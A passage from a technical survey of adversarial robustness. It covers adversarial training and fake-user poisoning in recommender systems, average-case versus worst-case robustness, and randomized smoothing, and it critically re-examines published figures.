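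A second, more realistic test used 200 pictures that other researchers had altered to fool a different set of models. When the three models reasoned before choosing among 30 labels, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.5% without adversarial training, from 56.0% to 65.5% with light training, and from 62.0% to 73.0% with extensive training. Two much larger models, with 72 and 90 billion parameters and no adversarial training, gained 5 and 0.5 points. McDonald and colleagues count only the gains of the adversarially trained models as statistically significant. However, with 200 pictures, the gains of 6.5 and 9.5 points are too close to show that light training increased the benefit of reasoning.

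The results mostly support the proposed explanation, and they mean that reasoning adds to adversarial training but does not replace it. The robust model is still less accurate on ordinary pictures, as is usual with adversarial training. Before any reasoning, the extensively trained version labelled 62.0% of the unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 69.5% for the standard one. The extra reasoning also uses more of the owner's computing power on every question, whether or not anyone has attacked the picture.

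### Protecting the system instead of the model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that many organisations may not need a robust model. They reviewed known attacks and found little evidence of them outside research. They consider many threats too unlikely to justify the computation and lost accuracy of robust training, or better handled outside the model, but they also identify cases where a robust model is necessary.

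A bank that reads cheques automatically, for example, can send cheques for large amounts to a clerk and reverse fraudulent payments later. These safeguards limit the damage from any misreading, whether an attacker or bad handwriting caused it, without reducing the system's accuracy. The argument is weaker when the classifier is itself the barrier, as in a spam filter, where attackers have a strong incentive and can keep trying. Limiting the number of attempts helps only partly, because an attacker can prepare adversarial examples on another model.

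## Adversarial training in recommender systems

Adversarial training lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers, but in recommender systems it often improves the recommendations. Attackers manipulate a recommender mainly through its training data, and the usual defence perturbs the model's parameters instead of its inputs. Both differences affect the trade-offs of robustness.

### Collaborative filtering

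Most recommenders in this research use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the behaviour of other users. The data usually record who bought, watched or visited what, and almost all possible pairs of user and item have no entry. In Gowalla, a dataset of visits that people logged in a phone app, the share of empty pairs is 99.96%.

Matrix factorization, the basic model of this kind, gives every user $u$ an embedding $p_u$ and every item $i$ an embedding $q_i$. These vectors are its only parameters. The predicted score is their inner product,

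$$\hat y_{ui} = p_u^\top q_i,$$

and the system recommends the highest-scoring items that the user has not yet chosen. Suppose a user has the embedding (1, 0), an item she liked has (0.6, 0.2), and an item she has never chosen has (0.2, 0.4). The scores are 0.6 and 0.2, so the liked item leads by 0.40.

Training usually minimises the Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) loss, which rewards such leads. For each recorded choice of an item $i$ by a user $u$, the trainer draws a random item $j$ that the user did not choose. The loss is

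$$L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta) = \sum_{(u,i,j)} -\ln \sigma(\hat y_{ui} - \hat y_{uj}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\Theta$ stands for all the embeddings. Trainers often add a small penalty on long embeddings. A lead of 0.40 gives a loss of 0.513. This is the loss of logistic regression, so BPR in effect trains a classifier that decides which of two items a user prefers.

### How fake users promote an item

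*Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides targeted fake-user attacks into push attacks, which promote a target item, and nuke attacks, which demote it. To look ordinary, a fake account also chooses other items, called filler items.

Training moves the embeddings of a user and the items they chose closer together. If the filler items are popular, the fake accounts end up near the many real users who like the same items. The target item moves towards the fake accounts, and so towards those real users, until it appears in their recommendations. Simple attacks choose filler items at random or by popularity, while stronger ones use gradients.

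The direct counterpart of adversarial training on images would be to find the most harmful set of fake users and train on the real data plus that set. There are far too many sets to try. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, give the number as roughly $|V|^{N\,|U^f|}$, for $|V|$ items and $|U^f|$ fake users with $N$ interactions each. In their tests on MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings, 60 fake users each choose 38 of 3,232 films, which gives about $10^{8{,}000}$ possibilities. More than $10^{5{,}000}$ remain after removing those that differ only in order. The defender has to retrain the recommender to evaluate even one of them.

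### Perturbing embeddings instead of data

He, He and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*, avoided this search by perturbing the embeddings. They could not perturb the inputs as one does with images, because the inputs are identity numbers. Changing user 512 to user 513 gives a different person, with different tastes. An embedding, however, can change slightly. Their method, APR, minimises

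$$L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta) + \lambda \max_{\|\Delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta + \Delta).$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to each embedding separately, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the adversarial term. He et al. mostly used $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$.

Each training step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, then moves the embeddings by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. This is FGSM with a Euclidean budget. For the user above, the lead changes fastest along the difference between the two item vectors, (0.4, −0.2), which has length 0.447. A perturbation of length 0.5 in the opposite direction changes the user's vector from (1, 0) to about (0.55, 0.22). The lead shrinks by 0.5 × 0.447, from 0.4 to 0.18, and the loss rises from 0.513 to 0.609. APR also perturbs the item vectors, and with all three vectors changed,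 the other item leads by 0.38 and the loss is 0.90.

The trainer then updates the original embeddings to lower both losses. Each pair influences the update in proportion to $1-\sigma(\text{lead})$. If only the user's vector is perturbed, this factor is 0.40 for the ordinary loss and 0.46 for the adversarial loss, so the user's vector moves slightly more than twice as far as under BPR alone.

APR needs at least two gradient computations per step instead of one, a much smaller increase than the ninefold increase for TRADES with a ten-step attack. Training starts from a model already fitted with BPR, because He and colleagues consider the perturbations useful only once the model begins to overfit.

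### The published gains

He et al. tested APR on three datasets with embeddings of 64 numbers. They held out one choice per user and counted how often it appeared among the model's top 100 recommendations. The last column of the table gives the number of parameters per recorded choice, calculated from the dataset sizes.

| Dataset | Hit rate with BPR | Hit rate with APR | Relative gain | Parameters per recorded choice |
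|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest (pictures) | 34.03% | 35.95% | 5.6% | 2.8 |
| Yelp (businesses) | 17.21% | 18.85% | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| Gowalla (places) | 50.72% | 57.63% | 13.6% | 5.5 |

Including results for shorter lists and a second measure, NDCG, the average gain was 11.2%. NDCG gives more credit when the held-out item is near the top of the list. Continuing to train with BPR for the same time brought little improvement. APR also did 2.9% better on average than NeuMF, a neural recommender then among the best.

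Adversarial training also made the embeddings more stable. Adversarial perturbations of length 0.5 lowered NDCG on Gowalla by 26.3% for the model trained with BPR and by 2.9% for the one trained with APR. The direction of the perturbation matters a great deal. At a length of 0.4, random perturbations lowered the BPR model's NDCG by 1.6%, while adversarial ones lowered it by 21.2%.

These tests used the same kind of one-step perturbation as the training. Image networks trained on FGSM examples can resist FGSM and still fail against attacks that take several smaller steps, so the 2.9% may understate the worst case. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) extends the one-step perturbation to multi-step versions. An outsider who poisons the data with fake accounts cannot set the embeddings directly, so a model that resists these perturbations may not resist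 poisoning.

Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues (2021) found smaller gains in an independent comparison, *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality*. They trained matrix factorization with both methods on a small MovieLens set and on Amazon ratings. APR raised NDCG by 3.15% on MovieLens and 4.63% on Amazon. Recall, the share of held-out items that the model recommends, rose by about 2.5% on each dataset, but the increases were not statistically significant.

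### A theorem for one item

*Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023) pointed out that no theory explained why APR's perturbations improve recommendations. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, proposed one. (This is a different group from the one behind TRADES.)

They study a recommender with a single item, which each of $n$ users either likes ($r = +1$) or dislikes ($r = -1$). A user's embedding starts as a random draw from

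$$u \sim \mathcal{N}(r\bar u,\, \sigma^2 I),$$

and the item's embedding $v$ starts as the average of $ru$ over all users. The system predicts "like" if the inner product of $u$ and $v$ is positive. The training loss is $-r\langle u, v\rangle$, summed over users.

This is the two-cloud problem of Schmidt and colleagues, with users as the examples and the item as the classifier that averages them. But in their problem, the attacker can alter the example that the classifier has to label. In the recommender, the perturbation affects only training, and a poisoning attacker adds fake users to the average.

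The theorem starts with a system trained for some number of epochs on the ordinary loss. It compares one further ordinary epoch with one epoch that includes the adversarial term. The adversarial epoch gives a user a lower probability of a wrong prediction if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\min(\|u\|, \|\bar u\|)}{\eta\lambda} \quad\text{and}\quad \|\bar u\| \gg \sigma,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A second theorem gives the same result for data that include fake users whose embeddings have bounded entries. Zhang and colleagues also derive upper and lower bounds on the improvement from each adversarial epoch. Within the limit on $\varepsilon$, both bounds rise as $\varepsilon$ grows.

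The reason becomes clearer from the update for a user who likes the item. An ordinary epoch changes $u$ to $u + \eta v$. Working out the same step from the adversarial loss gives

$$\Big(1-\frac{\eta\lambda\varepsilon}{\|u\|}\Big)u + \eta(1+\lambda)v.$$

The adversarial term shrinks the old user embedding $u$ and lengthens the step towards the item. Only the direction of $u$ affects the prediction, so both changes turn $u$ towards the correct answer faster. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a user embedding of length 2, the old embedding shrinks by 2.5% and the step doubles.

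Doubling the learning rate would double the step without any perturbation. Much of the proven advantage may therefore come from comparing a faster method with a slower one after the same number of epochs. The theorem does not show that ordinary training would still end up worse if it had a better learning rate or more time.

The conditions also limit how far the theorem applies in practice. The second condition requires very little noise. If $\|\bar u\|$ is five times $\sigma$, a system given $\bar u$ would misjudge fewer than one user in a million before any training, leaving almost no error to remove. The first condition is very loose. With a learning rate of 0.05, $\lambda = 1$ and vectors of length 1, it allows any $\varepsilon$ below 20. In He and colleagues' experiments, which used a different model, accuracy fell sharply once $\varepsilon$ exceeded 1.

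### Larger perturbations for some users

The limit on $\varepsilon$ grows with the length of the user's embedding, so Zhang and colleagues give users different budgets. Their method, PamaCF, follows APR but sets the budget for user $u$ to

$$\rho \cdot \sigma\!\left(\frac{\|u\| - m}{m}\right),$$

where $m$ is the average length of all user embeddings, $\rho$ is a common scale and $\sigma$ is again the function in the BPR loss. With $\rho = 0.9$, a user with an embedding of average length gets a budget of 0.45. A user with an embedding twice as long gets 0.66, and one with an embedding half as long gets 0.34.

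The method was tested on Gowalla, MIND (a set of news-reading records) and a newer Yelp dataset. The table gives recall for the top 20 recommendations when there are no fake users.

| Dataset | Matrix factorization alone | With APR | With PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 11.35% | 13.06% | 13.48% |
| Yelp2018 | 3.76% | 4.09% | 4.18% |
| MIND | 1.20% | 1.22% | 1.30% |

PamaCF's headline gain of 13.84% is relative to matrix factorization alone and is an average over 14 settings, most of them with poisoned data. On clean data alone, the average gain is about 12.8%. Most of the gain comes from adversarial training in general, since PamaCF improves on APR, an earlier adversarial training method, by only 2% to 7%.

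The corresponding average gain in NDCG, 22.04%, is less reliable. On Gowalla, the undefended model's NDCG rose from 7.16% on clean data to 8.17% under one of the stronger attacks, although its recall fell. Fake users should not improve a recommender's ranking by 14%. The clean and attacked baselines may have trained for different lengths of time, which could explain the rise. In the Pinterest runs of He and colleagues, longer BPR training also raised NDCG while the hit rate fell. If the clean baseline was poorly trained, PamaCF's gain on clean data would look too large.

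Defences that try to detect fake accounts have lower recall. GraphRfi, which combines recommendation with fraud detection, lowered recall on the Gowalla dataset from 11.35% to 10.43% when there was no attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to the detector mistaking genuine users for fake ones.

Attack success was the share of real users who had a target item in their top 50 after the attack. The target items reached no one's top 50 without an attack. The random attack chooses filler items at random, the popular attack chooses popular ones, and DP and Rev optimise the fake users.

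| Dataset | Attack | No defence | APR | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | Random | 0.148% | 0.201% | 0.070% |
| Gowalla | Popular | 0.120% | 0.184% | 0.064% |
| Gowalla | DP | 0.201% | 0.034% | 0.021% |
| Gowalla | Rev | 0.246% | 0.261% | 0.079% |
| Yelp2018 | Random | 0.035% | 0.012% | 0.010% |
| Yelp2018 | Popular | 0.073% | 0.057% | 0.028% |
| Yelp2018 | DP | 0.223% | 0.185% | 0.135% |
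| Yelp2018 | Rev | 0.153% | 0.098% | 0.045% |
| MIND | Random | 0.032% | 0.083% | 0.012% |
| MIND | Popular | 0.169% | 0.068% | 0.016% |
| MIND | DP | 0.023% | 0.008% | 0.000% |

PamaCF had the lowest attack success in every row, and it also did better than the other defences in the study. The paper's introduction gives its average reduction in attack success, compared with the best earlier defence, as 44.92%, while the results section gives 49.92%. The 11 individual reductions in the paper average 48.9%. In two of the Gowalla settings, the best alternative was the undefended model, because every earlier defence made the attack more successful.

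In absolute terms, even the most successful attack in the table got its target recommended to only about one user in 400, and PamaCF reduced this to about one in 1,270. With so few hits, the results vary considerably between runs. For example, APR's 0.201% against the random attack on Gowalla has a standard deviation of 0.091 percentage points.

### Why accuracy need not fall

In image classification, the attacker's budget is fixed relative to the picture, which the network cannot enlarge, but a recommender can reduce the relative effect of a perturbation by lengthening its embeddings. Doubling the length of every vector in the earlier example keeps the recommendations in the same order and raises the liked item's lead from 0.40 to 1.60. A perturbation of length 0.5 on the user's vector then lowers the lead by 0.45, or 28%, compared with 56% before the doubling.

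A matrix factorization model can protect any strict ranking against perturbations of a fixed length by making its embeddings long enough, so no conflict like the one Tsipras and colleagues proved can arise between the ranking and this kind of robustness. Xiangnan He and colleagues observed that adversarial personalized ranking (APR) lengthens the embeddings, whereas the usual penalty on long embeddings shortens them. They also noted that lengthening alone cannot improve recommendations, so it does not explain why accuracy rises, only why it need not fall.

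Regularisation probably explains part of the rise. A recommender has few observations for each user and many parameters, so it can easily memorise chance patterns. Adversarial training requires the loss to stay low throughout a neighbourhood of the embeddings, so the model cannot rely on their exact values. Sharpness-aware minimisation uses the same idea without an attacker. As Xie and colleagues explain, it finds the highest loss within a small neighbourhood of the parameters and then lowers it to improve accuracy on new data.

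The results of He and colleagues fit this account. APR's gain was larger on datasets with more parameters per recorded choice, though three datasets are too few to establish a trend. The gain was smaller with short embeddings, which leave less room for overfitting. APR with embeddings of 32 numbers beat BPR with embeddings of 64.

A second possibility is that APR restarts training that had almost stopped. Once a chosen item has a large lead, BPR hardly updates the embeddings. At a lead of 5 the update factor is 0.007, but if a perturbation cuts the lead to 2, the factor for the adversarial term is 0.12, about 18 times as large. When Anelli and colleagues measured this effect on Amazon ratings, the factor was below 0.01 for more than 85% of training examples after a few epochs of BPR. With APR, the adversarial factor was below 0.1 for fewer than 10% of them, even after 100 epochs. This could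 also explain why extra BPR epochs helped so little in the earlier experiments.

Adversarial personalized ranking (APR) strengthens the bias toward popular items that Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR) already has, because it keeps the training updates large for longer. Both methods train on pairs of items, one that the user chose and one drawn uniformly from the whole catalogue. In the Amazon data, the most popular 20% of items supplied 57% of the choices, so training raises their scores more often than it lowers them.

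Anelli and colleagues found that APR raised the average popularity of recommended items by 23% on the Amazon data. The share of recommendations that went to the less popular 80% of the catalogue fell from 35% to 28%, and the share of items recommended to at least one user fell from 99.4% to 90.6%. On the MovieLens data, the changes were below 2%. APR can therefore improve accuracy while reducing variety, which the hit rate does not measure.

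The gains in accuracy appear on clean data, which contains no fake users, so better protection against them cannot explain the gains. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, APR raised recall in all 14 settings but made the attack more successful in four of 11. An embedding perturbation of limited size in any direction only approximates the effect of fake users, who can move the target item's embedding far in a consistent direction. APR can improve the model as a whole without blocking that movement.

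### Tests against newer attacks

Xie and colleagues tested PamaCF in April 2026 against RevAdv, called Rev in the table above, and against newer attacks, including their own, SharpAP. An attacker usually does not know which model a platform runs, so existing attacks optimise the fake users against a substitute model. SharpAP perturbs the substitute's parameters to find a nearby version on which the attack works worst, then improves the fake users against that version. This is the same kind of parameter perturbation that APR uses, but here it helps the attacker. The resulting fake users work better on other models.

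One test targets a group of users, the women in the MovieLens-1M data. The attacker wants five popular films to be recommended to women but not to men. D@10 is the share of women with at least one target film in their top ten recommendations minus the same share for men. The table covers two models: matrix factorization with the BPR loss, and LightGCN, which also combines each user's embedding with those of connected items and users. SharpAP is an addition to an existing attack, here RevAdv.

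| Attack | Model | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevAdv | BPR | 0.0112 | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |
| RevAdv | LightGCN | 0.0351 | 0.0498 | 0.0445 |
| RevAdv with SharpAP | BPR | 0.0112 | 0.0362 | 0.0234 |
| RevAdv with SharpAP | LightGCN | 0.0351 | 0.0626 | 0.0522 |

PamaCF lowers the RevAdv figures by 20% and 11%. These percentages are not comparable to the 45% to 50% reductions that Zhang and colleagues reported, because D@10 is a difference between two groups and is above zero even without an attack, since women and men see the target films at different rates. PamaCF removes about 73% of the increase over the no-attack figure on BPR and 36% on LightGCN. These estimates are rough, since PamaCF may also change the difference between the groups when there are no fake users.

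The original measure was the hit rate, over all users, of items that no one saw without an attack, in lists of 50 recommendations. The original percentages compare PamaCF with the best alternative, whereas the 20% and 11% compare it with no defence. The datasets and the popularity of the target items also differ.

Attacks on all users are closer to the original test. The RevAdv attack put at least one of five target films in the top ten for 1.25% of users on BPR and 1.86% on LightGCN. The PamaCF defence lowered this to 1.19% and 1.67%. Against SharpAP, an improved attack, PamaCF lowered the share from 1.81% to 1.46% on BPR and from 2.59% to 2.16% on LightGCN. SharpAP was therefore more successful against PamaCF than RevAdv was against no defence. These percentages also include users who would have seen a target film without an attack.

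PamaCF still did better than the two other defences in 22 of 24 comparisons, though often by a small margin. Of those two defences, PCA removes suspected fake users, and APT adds the defender's own fake users to counteract the attacker's. The attackers all optimised their fake users against an ordinary substitute model rather than against PamaCF. These figures may therefore overstate the protection, because attacks designed for a particular defence have often broken image defences that earlier attacks could not.

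### Recommenders that use images or sequences

Some recommenders also use product photographs, which a seller can alter without adding fake users. This evasion attack resembles those on image classifiers. *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System* (2018) introduced AMR, a defence for these recommenders, and reported a positive effect on image recommendation and on product recommendation with photographs. Anelli and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that APR's protection extends to recommenders that use images.

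These results do not show that a recommender can become robust to altered photographs without losing accuracy. *From Intrinsic to Counterfactual* (2021) describes AMR as perturbing an image's features, the list of numbers that an image network has already extracted from the image. An attacker changes the pixels, and a small change in pixels can cause a large change in those features. Protecting against this may require a robust image network, which would extract less informative features if it ignored fragile but predictive patterns. The resulting loss in recommendation accuracy would depend on how much the system relies on photographs, since it can also use past choices.

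Sequential recommenders predict the next item from the order of a user's recent choices, so an attacker who can add or replace an entry in that history changes the input directly. The entries are item IDs, and replacing one can change the meaning of the sequence, so a small perturbation of the embeddings may represent this attack poorly. Zhang and colleagues leave sequential recommendation to future work, and their theorem does not cover it. It remains an open question whether adversarial training raises or lowers the accuracy of sequential recommenders, and the gains in matrix factorization are not enough to settle it.

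## Random noise, worst cases and the price of a guarantee

An attacker searches for the worst permitted change to an input, whereas camera noise and other accidental disturbances aren't chosen to cause errors. Some researchers therefore measure how often a model's prediction stays the same under random changes. This weaker kind of robustness reduces clean accuracy much less than robustness to attacks does, but a model can withstand almost every random change and still fail against every attacker. Randomized smoothing nevertheless uses random noise to give a guarantee against attackers.

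### A flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions

A network is robust in the worst case on a given picture only if no permitted change to the picture alters the network's answer. Its average-case robustness on that picture is the share of random changes that leave the answer the same. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defined robustness to attacks and robustness to random noise separately, and the two can differ greatly when there are many input values.

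Suppose a two-class classifier of CIFAR-10 pictures has a flat decision boundary, and a picture lies at a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from it. An attacker who moves the picture straight towards the boundary can cross it with a change of just over 0.5. Suppose instead that random noise changes each of the picture's 3,072 values by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The total length of this noise is about $0.1 \times \sqrt{3{,}072}$, or 5.5, which is 11 times the length of the attacker's change, but the noise moves the picture across the boundary only about 3 times in 10 million.

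Only noise at right angles to the boundary can push the picture across it, and the rest moves the picture parallel to the boundary. The noise in that one direction has a standard deviation of 0.1, however many other directions there are, so crossing the boundary, which is 0.5 away, takes a move of five standard deviations. For the noise to cross even 1% of the time, its standard deviation in each direction would have to be about 0.21 and its total length about 12.

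A model can therefore pass a test with random noise even if any attacker can defeat it. If all 10,000 test pictures were 0.5 from a flat boundary and a tester tried 100 noisy copies of each, the tester would have a 75% chance of seeing no errors. An attacker with a budget slightly above 0.5 would reduce the same model's accuracy to 0%. A single gradient gives the attacker the direction to the boundary, so the attack doesn't require luck or many attempts.

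### Estimating average-case robustness

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, define the measure for a network with class scores $f_i$ as

$$p_\sigma(x) = P_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\Big[\arg\max_i f_i(x+\epsilon) = t\Big],$$

where $t$ is the class that the network predicts for the unaltered picture $x$. The prediction need not be correct, so a picture that the network mislabels consistently also gets a high value.

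For a linear classifier with two classes, $p_\sigma = \Phi(r/\sigma)$, where $r$ is the distance to the boundary and $\Phi$ is again the cumulative standard normal distribution. In the example above, this is $\Phi(5)$. With more classes, there is a boundary between the predicted class and each of the others, and the noise may cross several at once. Suppose it crosses each of two boundaries 10% of the time. The prediction stays the same 81% of the time if the boundaries are perpendicular, 90% if they coincide, and 80% if they lie on opposite sides of the picture. Han and colleagues account for these overlaps with a multivariate normal distribution that has one dimension for each competing class and depends on the angles between the boundaries.

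Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the direct method is to add noise many times and count the outcomes. The error of the resulting estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws. If the true value is 90%, 100 draws give a typical error of 3 percentage points, and 10,000 draws give 0.3. Han and colleagues found that, for small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the estimate needed around 10,000 draws per picture to settle.

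They propose two shortcuts. The first uses the network's scores and gradients at the picture to replace each boundary with a flat one, then applies the linear formula. This works well for small amounts of noise but less well when the noise reaches regions where the boundary bends. The second first averages the scores and gradients over a few noisy copies (about five are enough), so that the flat boundary fits the whole neighbourhood better.

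Estimating the measure for 50 CIFAR-10 pictures on a graphics processor took 19 minutes and 56 seconds with 10,000 draws per picture, 2 seconds with the first shortcut and 6 seconds with the second. These times imply that the shortcuts are about 600 and 200 times faster, although the paper's text reports speed-ups of only 35 and 17 times. Both shortcuts become less accurate as the noise grows, but they stay accurate at higher noise levels on networks trained with a penalty on steep gradients, whose scores are closer to linear.

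### What the measure adds

The distance to a flat boundary between two classes determines average-case robustness, so measuring both adds no information. Average-case robustness becomes informative when the boundary has several sides. For example, two pictures may both be 0.5 from an error, but the first has one flat boundary at that distance and the second has 100, all perpendicular to one another. With noise of 0.2 per value, the first picture changes label 0.6% of the time and the second 46% of the time. Both fail the worst-case test at a budget just above 0.5, but someone making random changes would probably find an error for the second picture within a few tries.

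The measure also identifies vulnerable pictures that the classifier's confidence does not. Han and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures with high average-case robustness from those with low, and it was right 92% of the time on new CIFAR-10 pictures. When they instead sorted the pictures by the probability that the classifier gave its answer, a network of the same design was right only 58% of the time. The least robust pictures tended to have muted colours and an object similar in colour to its background. Average-case robustness also differed greatly between classes.

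Han and colleagues recommend average-case robustness for understanding and debugging models, and worst-case robustness for security. The two are exactly linked only if the noise stays within the attacker's budget. An average-case value below 1 then means that an adversarial example exists. Gaussian noise has no maximum length, so a value below 1 may come from changes far outside the budget.

Confining the noise to the permitted changes makes the link exact but nearly impossible to use. Suppose the budget is 0.6 and the flat boundary is again 0.5 away, so the picture is vulnerable. If the noise is spread evenly over all permitted changes, less than $10^{-790}$ of it crosses the boundary, a share that no practical amount of sampling could distinguish from zero.

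### Training for something in between

Since one measure ignores rare errors and the other considers nothing else, several groups have looked for a compromise. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use a scale with the two measures at its ends. (Two of them, Rice and Kolter, also worked on the study of robust overfitting.) For a picture with loss $\ell(\delta)$ after a change $\delta$, they compute

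$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\ell(\delta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

At $q = 1$ this is the average loss over random changes. As $q$ grows, large losses count for more, and in the limit only the largest matters. If the loss is 0.1 for 99.9% of changes and 10 for the other 0.1%, the result is 0.11 at $q = 1$, 5.0 at $q = 10$ and 9.3 at $q = 100$.

Random draws estimate this badly for large $q$ because they rarely include the high-loss changes that matter. Rice and colleagues instead use gradients to steer sampling increasingly towards high-loss changes, then take the geometric mean of the losses. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for a maximum-norm budget of 0.03.

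| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| With random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

Training with random noise gives the lowest loss up to $q = 10$, and adversarial training gives the lowest loss from $q = 100$ upward. Even at $q = 1{,}000$, the standard network's estimated loss is less than a third of its loss under attack, so a model can do well over most of this scale and still be easy to attack.

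The scale can also serve as a training objective. On handwritten digits, the loss under PGD was 7.36 after training with random noise, 1.65 after training at $q = 1{,}000$, and 0.27 after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues could not train well at large $q$ because the method needed too many samples per picture.

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) let the trainer choose a tolerance $\rho$. A picture counts as an error only if the network mislabels more than a fraction $\rho$ of randomly changed copies of it. That rule has no useful gradient, so their training method minimises the average of the largest fraction $\rho$ of the losses. With 100 random changes and a tolerance of 5%, this is the average of the five largest losses. The method takes less computation than adversarial training because it runs no attack during training.

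The table compares it with other methods on CIFAR-10, for changes of up to 8/255. The last column gives the share of pictures that the network labels correctly under at least 99% of random changes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Correct under 99% of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| With random noise | 94.21% | 1.08% | 79.19% |
| Method of Rice and colleagues | 85.07% | 3.24% | 74.76% |
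| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| TRADES | 80.42% | 48.54% | 78.65% |
| Method of Robey and colleagues | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

The new method lost about half a point of clean accuracy and had the best score in the last column, but an attacker defeated it almost every time. Its lead over adversarial training comes from its higher clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network lost only 2.1 points between clean pictures and the last column, compared with 5.3 for the new method and 15.2 for standard training. Lowering the tolerance raises the new method's accuracy under attack but reduces its clean accuracy, which is its main advantage.

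Robey and colleagues also proved that the trade-off with clean accuracy can disappear as the input dimension $d$ grows. For linear classifiers and two overlapping normal distributions, the gap between the lowest achievable error rate under their rule and the lowest clean error rate shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ for any fixed tolerance above zero, but it does not shrink when the tolerance is zero.

Requiring a classifier to withstand most random changes hardly reduces its accuracy because the requirement hardly constrains it, as the flat boundary shows. For a picture with 3,072 values and a Euclidean budget of 0.5, 99% of random changes move the picture less than 0.021 towards a given flat boundary. Even if only one random change in a million may cross the boundary, the classifier needs a margin of only 0.043, whereas an attacker can move the picture the full 0.5 towards the boundary.

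They also constructed learning problems in which tolerating a few errors greatly reduces the number of training examples needed. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) examines whether relaxing the worst-case requirement in this way lets learners succeed just by minimising training loss.

The broadest comparison, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives less support to training aimed at random changes. It evaluated 229 networks on seven datasets and found that adversarial training usually improved robustness to both random changes and attacks more than methods designed for random changes did. Those methods kept higher clean accuracy and had a smaller gap between training and test results, but were less robust to attacks. A hybrid method, which trains on adversarial examples surrounded by many other misclassified inputs, combined some of the advantages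 of both but took longer to train.

A newer method trains on adversarial examples but gives the most extreme ones less weight. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, generate several adversarial versions of a picture and weight each in proportion to $e^{-c\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its loss and $c$ is a constant. If $c = 1$ and two versions have losses of 0.5 and 3, the first gets 92% of the weight. They report that the method consistently improves robustness to random changes, and that the same weighting also improves it in ordinary PGD training.

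Their theory starts from a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that the network labels correctly. Most of the bound's terms cancel when written out, leaving the average loss under Gaussian noise to be minimised. The bound works because a mislabelled picture has a cross-entropy loss of at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so an average loss of 0.07 means that the network mislabels at most about 10% of noisy copies. The adversarial examples and their weights are used to estimate this average, so the theory gives no guarantee about the worst case.

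### Turning noise into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing gets a guarantee from average-case robustness by changing the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any network $f$ and define a smoothed classifier $g$ that returns the class $f$ most often gives to noisy copies of the picture:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c P\big(f(x+\epsilon)=c\big), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

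If $f$ gives the top class with probability at least $p > \tfrac12$, then $g$ returns the same class for every picture within a Euclidean distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99% agreement, $R$ is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. The radius can be slightly larger if the tester also knows that the second most common class is rare.

In the proof, the network most favourable to the attacker, among all those with the same agreement $p$, has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of length $\|\delta\|_2$ lowers this network's agreement to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. In the example, a change of length 0.5 lowers it from 99% to 91%, and a change of length 1 lowers it to 63%. At length 1.16 it reaches 50%, where the majority can switch. Any other network with the same starting agreement keeps at least as much agreement under a change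 of the same length.

The guarantee applies only to $g$, the vote over noisy copies. The original network $f$ may still mislabel a slightly altered picture, even though the vote stays the same. The proof doesn't depend on the network's design, which is why the method scales. In 2019, exact checking methods could handle networks with at most about 100,000 units, and smoothing was the only defence with a guarantee that anyone had shown to work on full-size ImageNet pictures.

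The guarantee also complements AutoAttack. AutoAttack gives an upper estimate of robust accuracy, while certified accuracy gives a lower estimate. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least the stated size.

### What the guarantee costs

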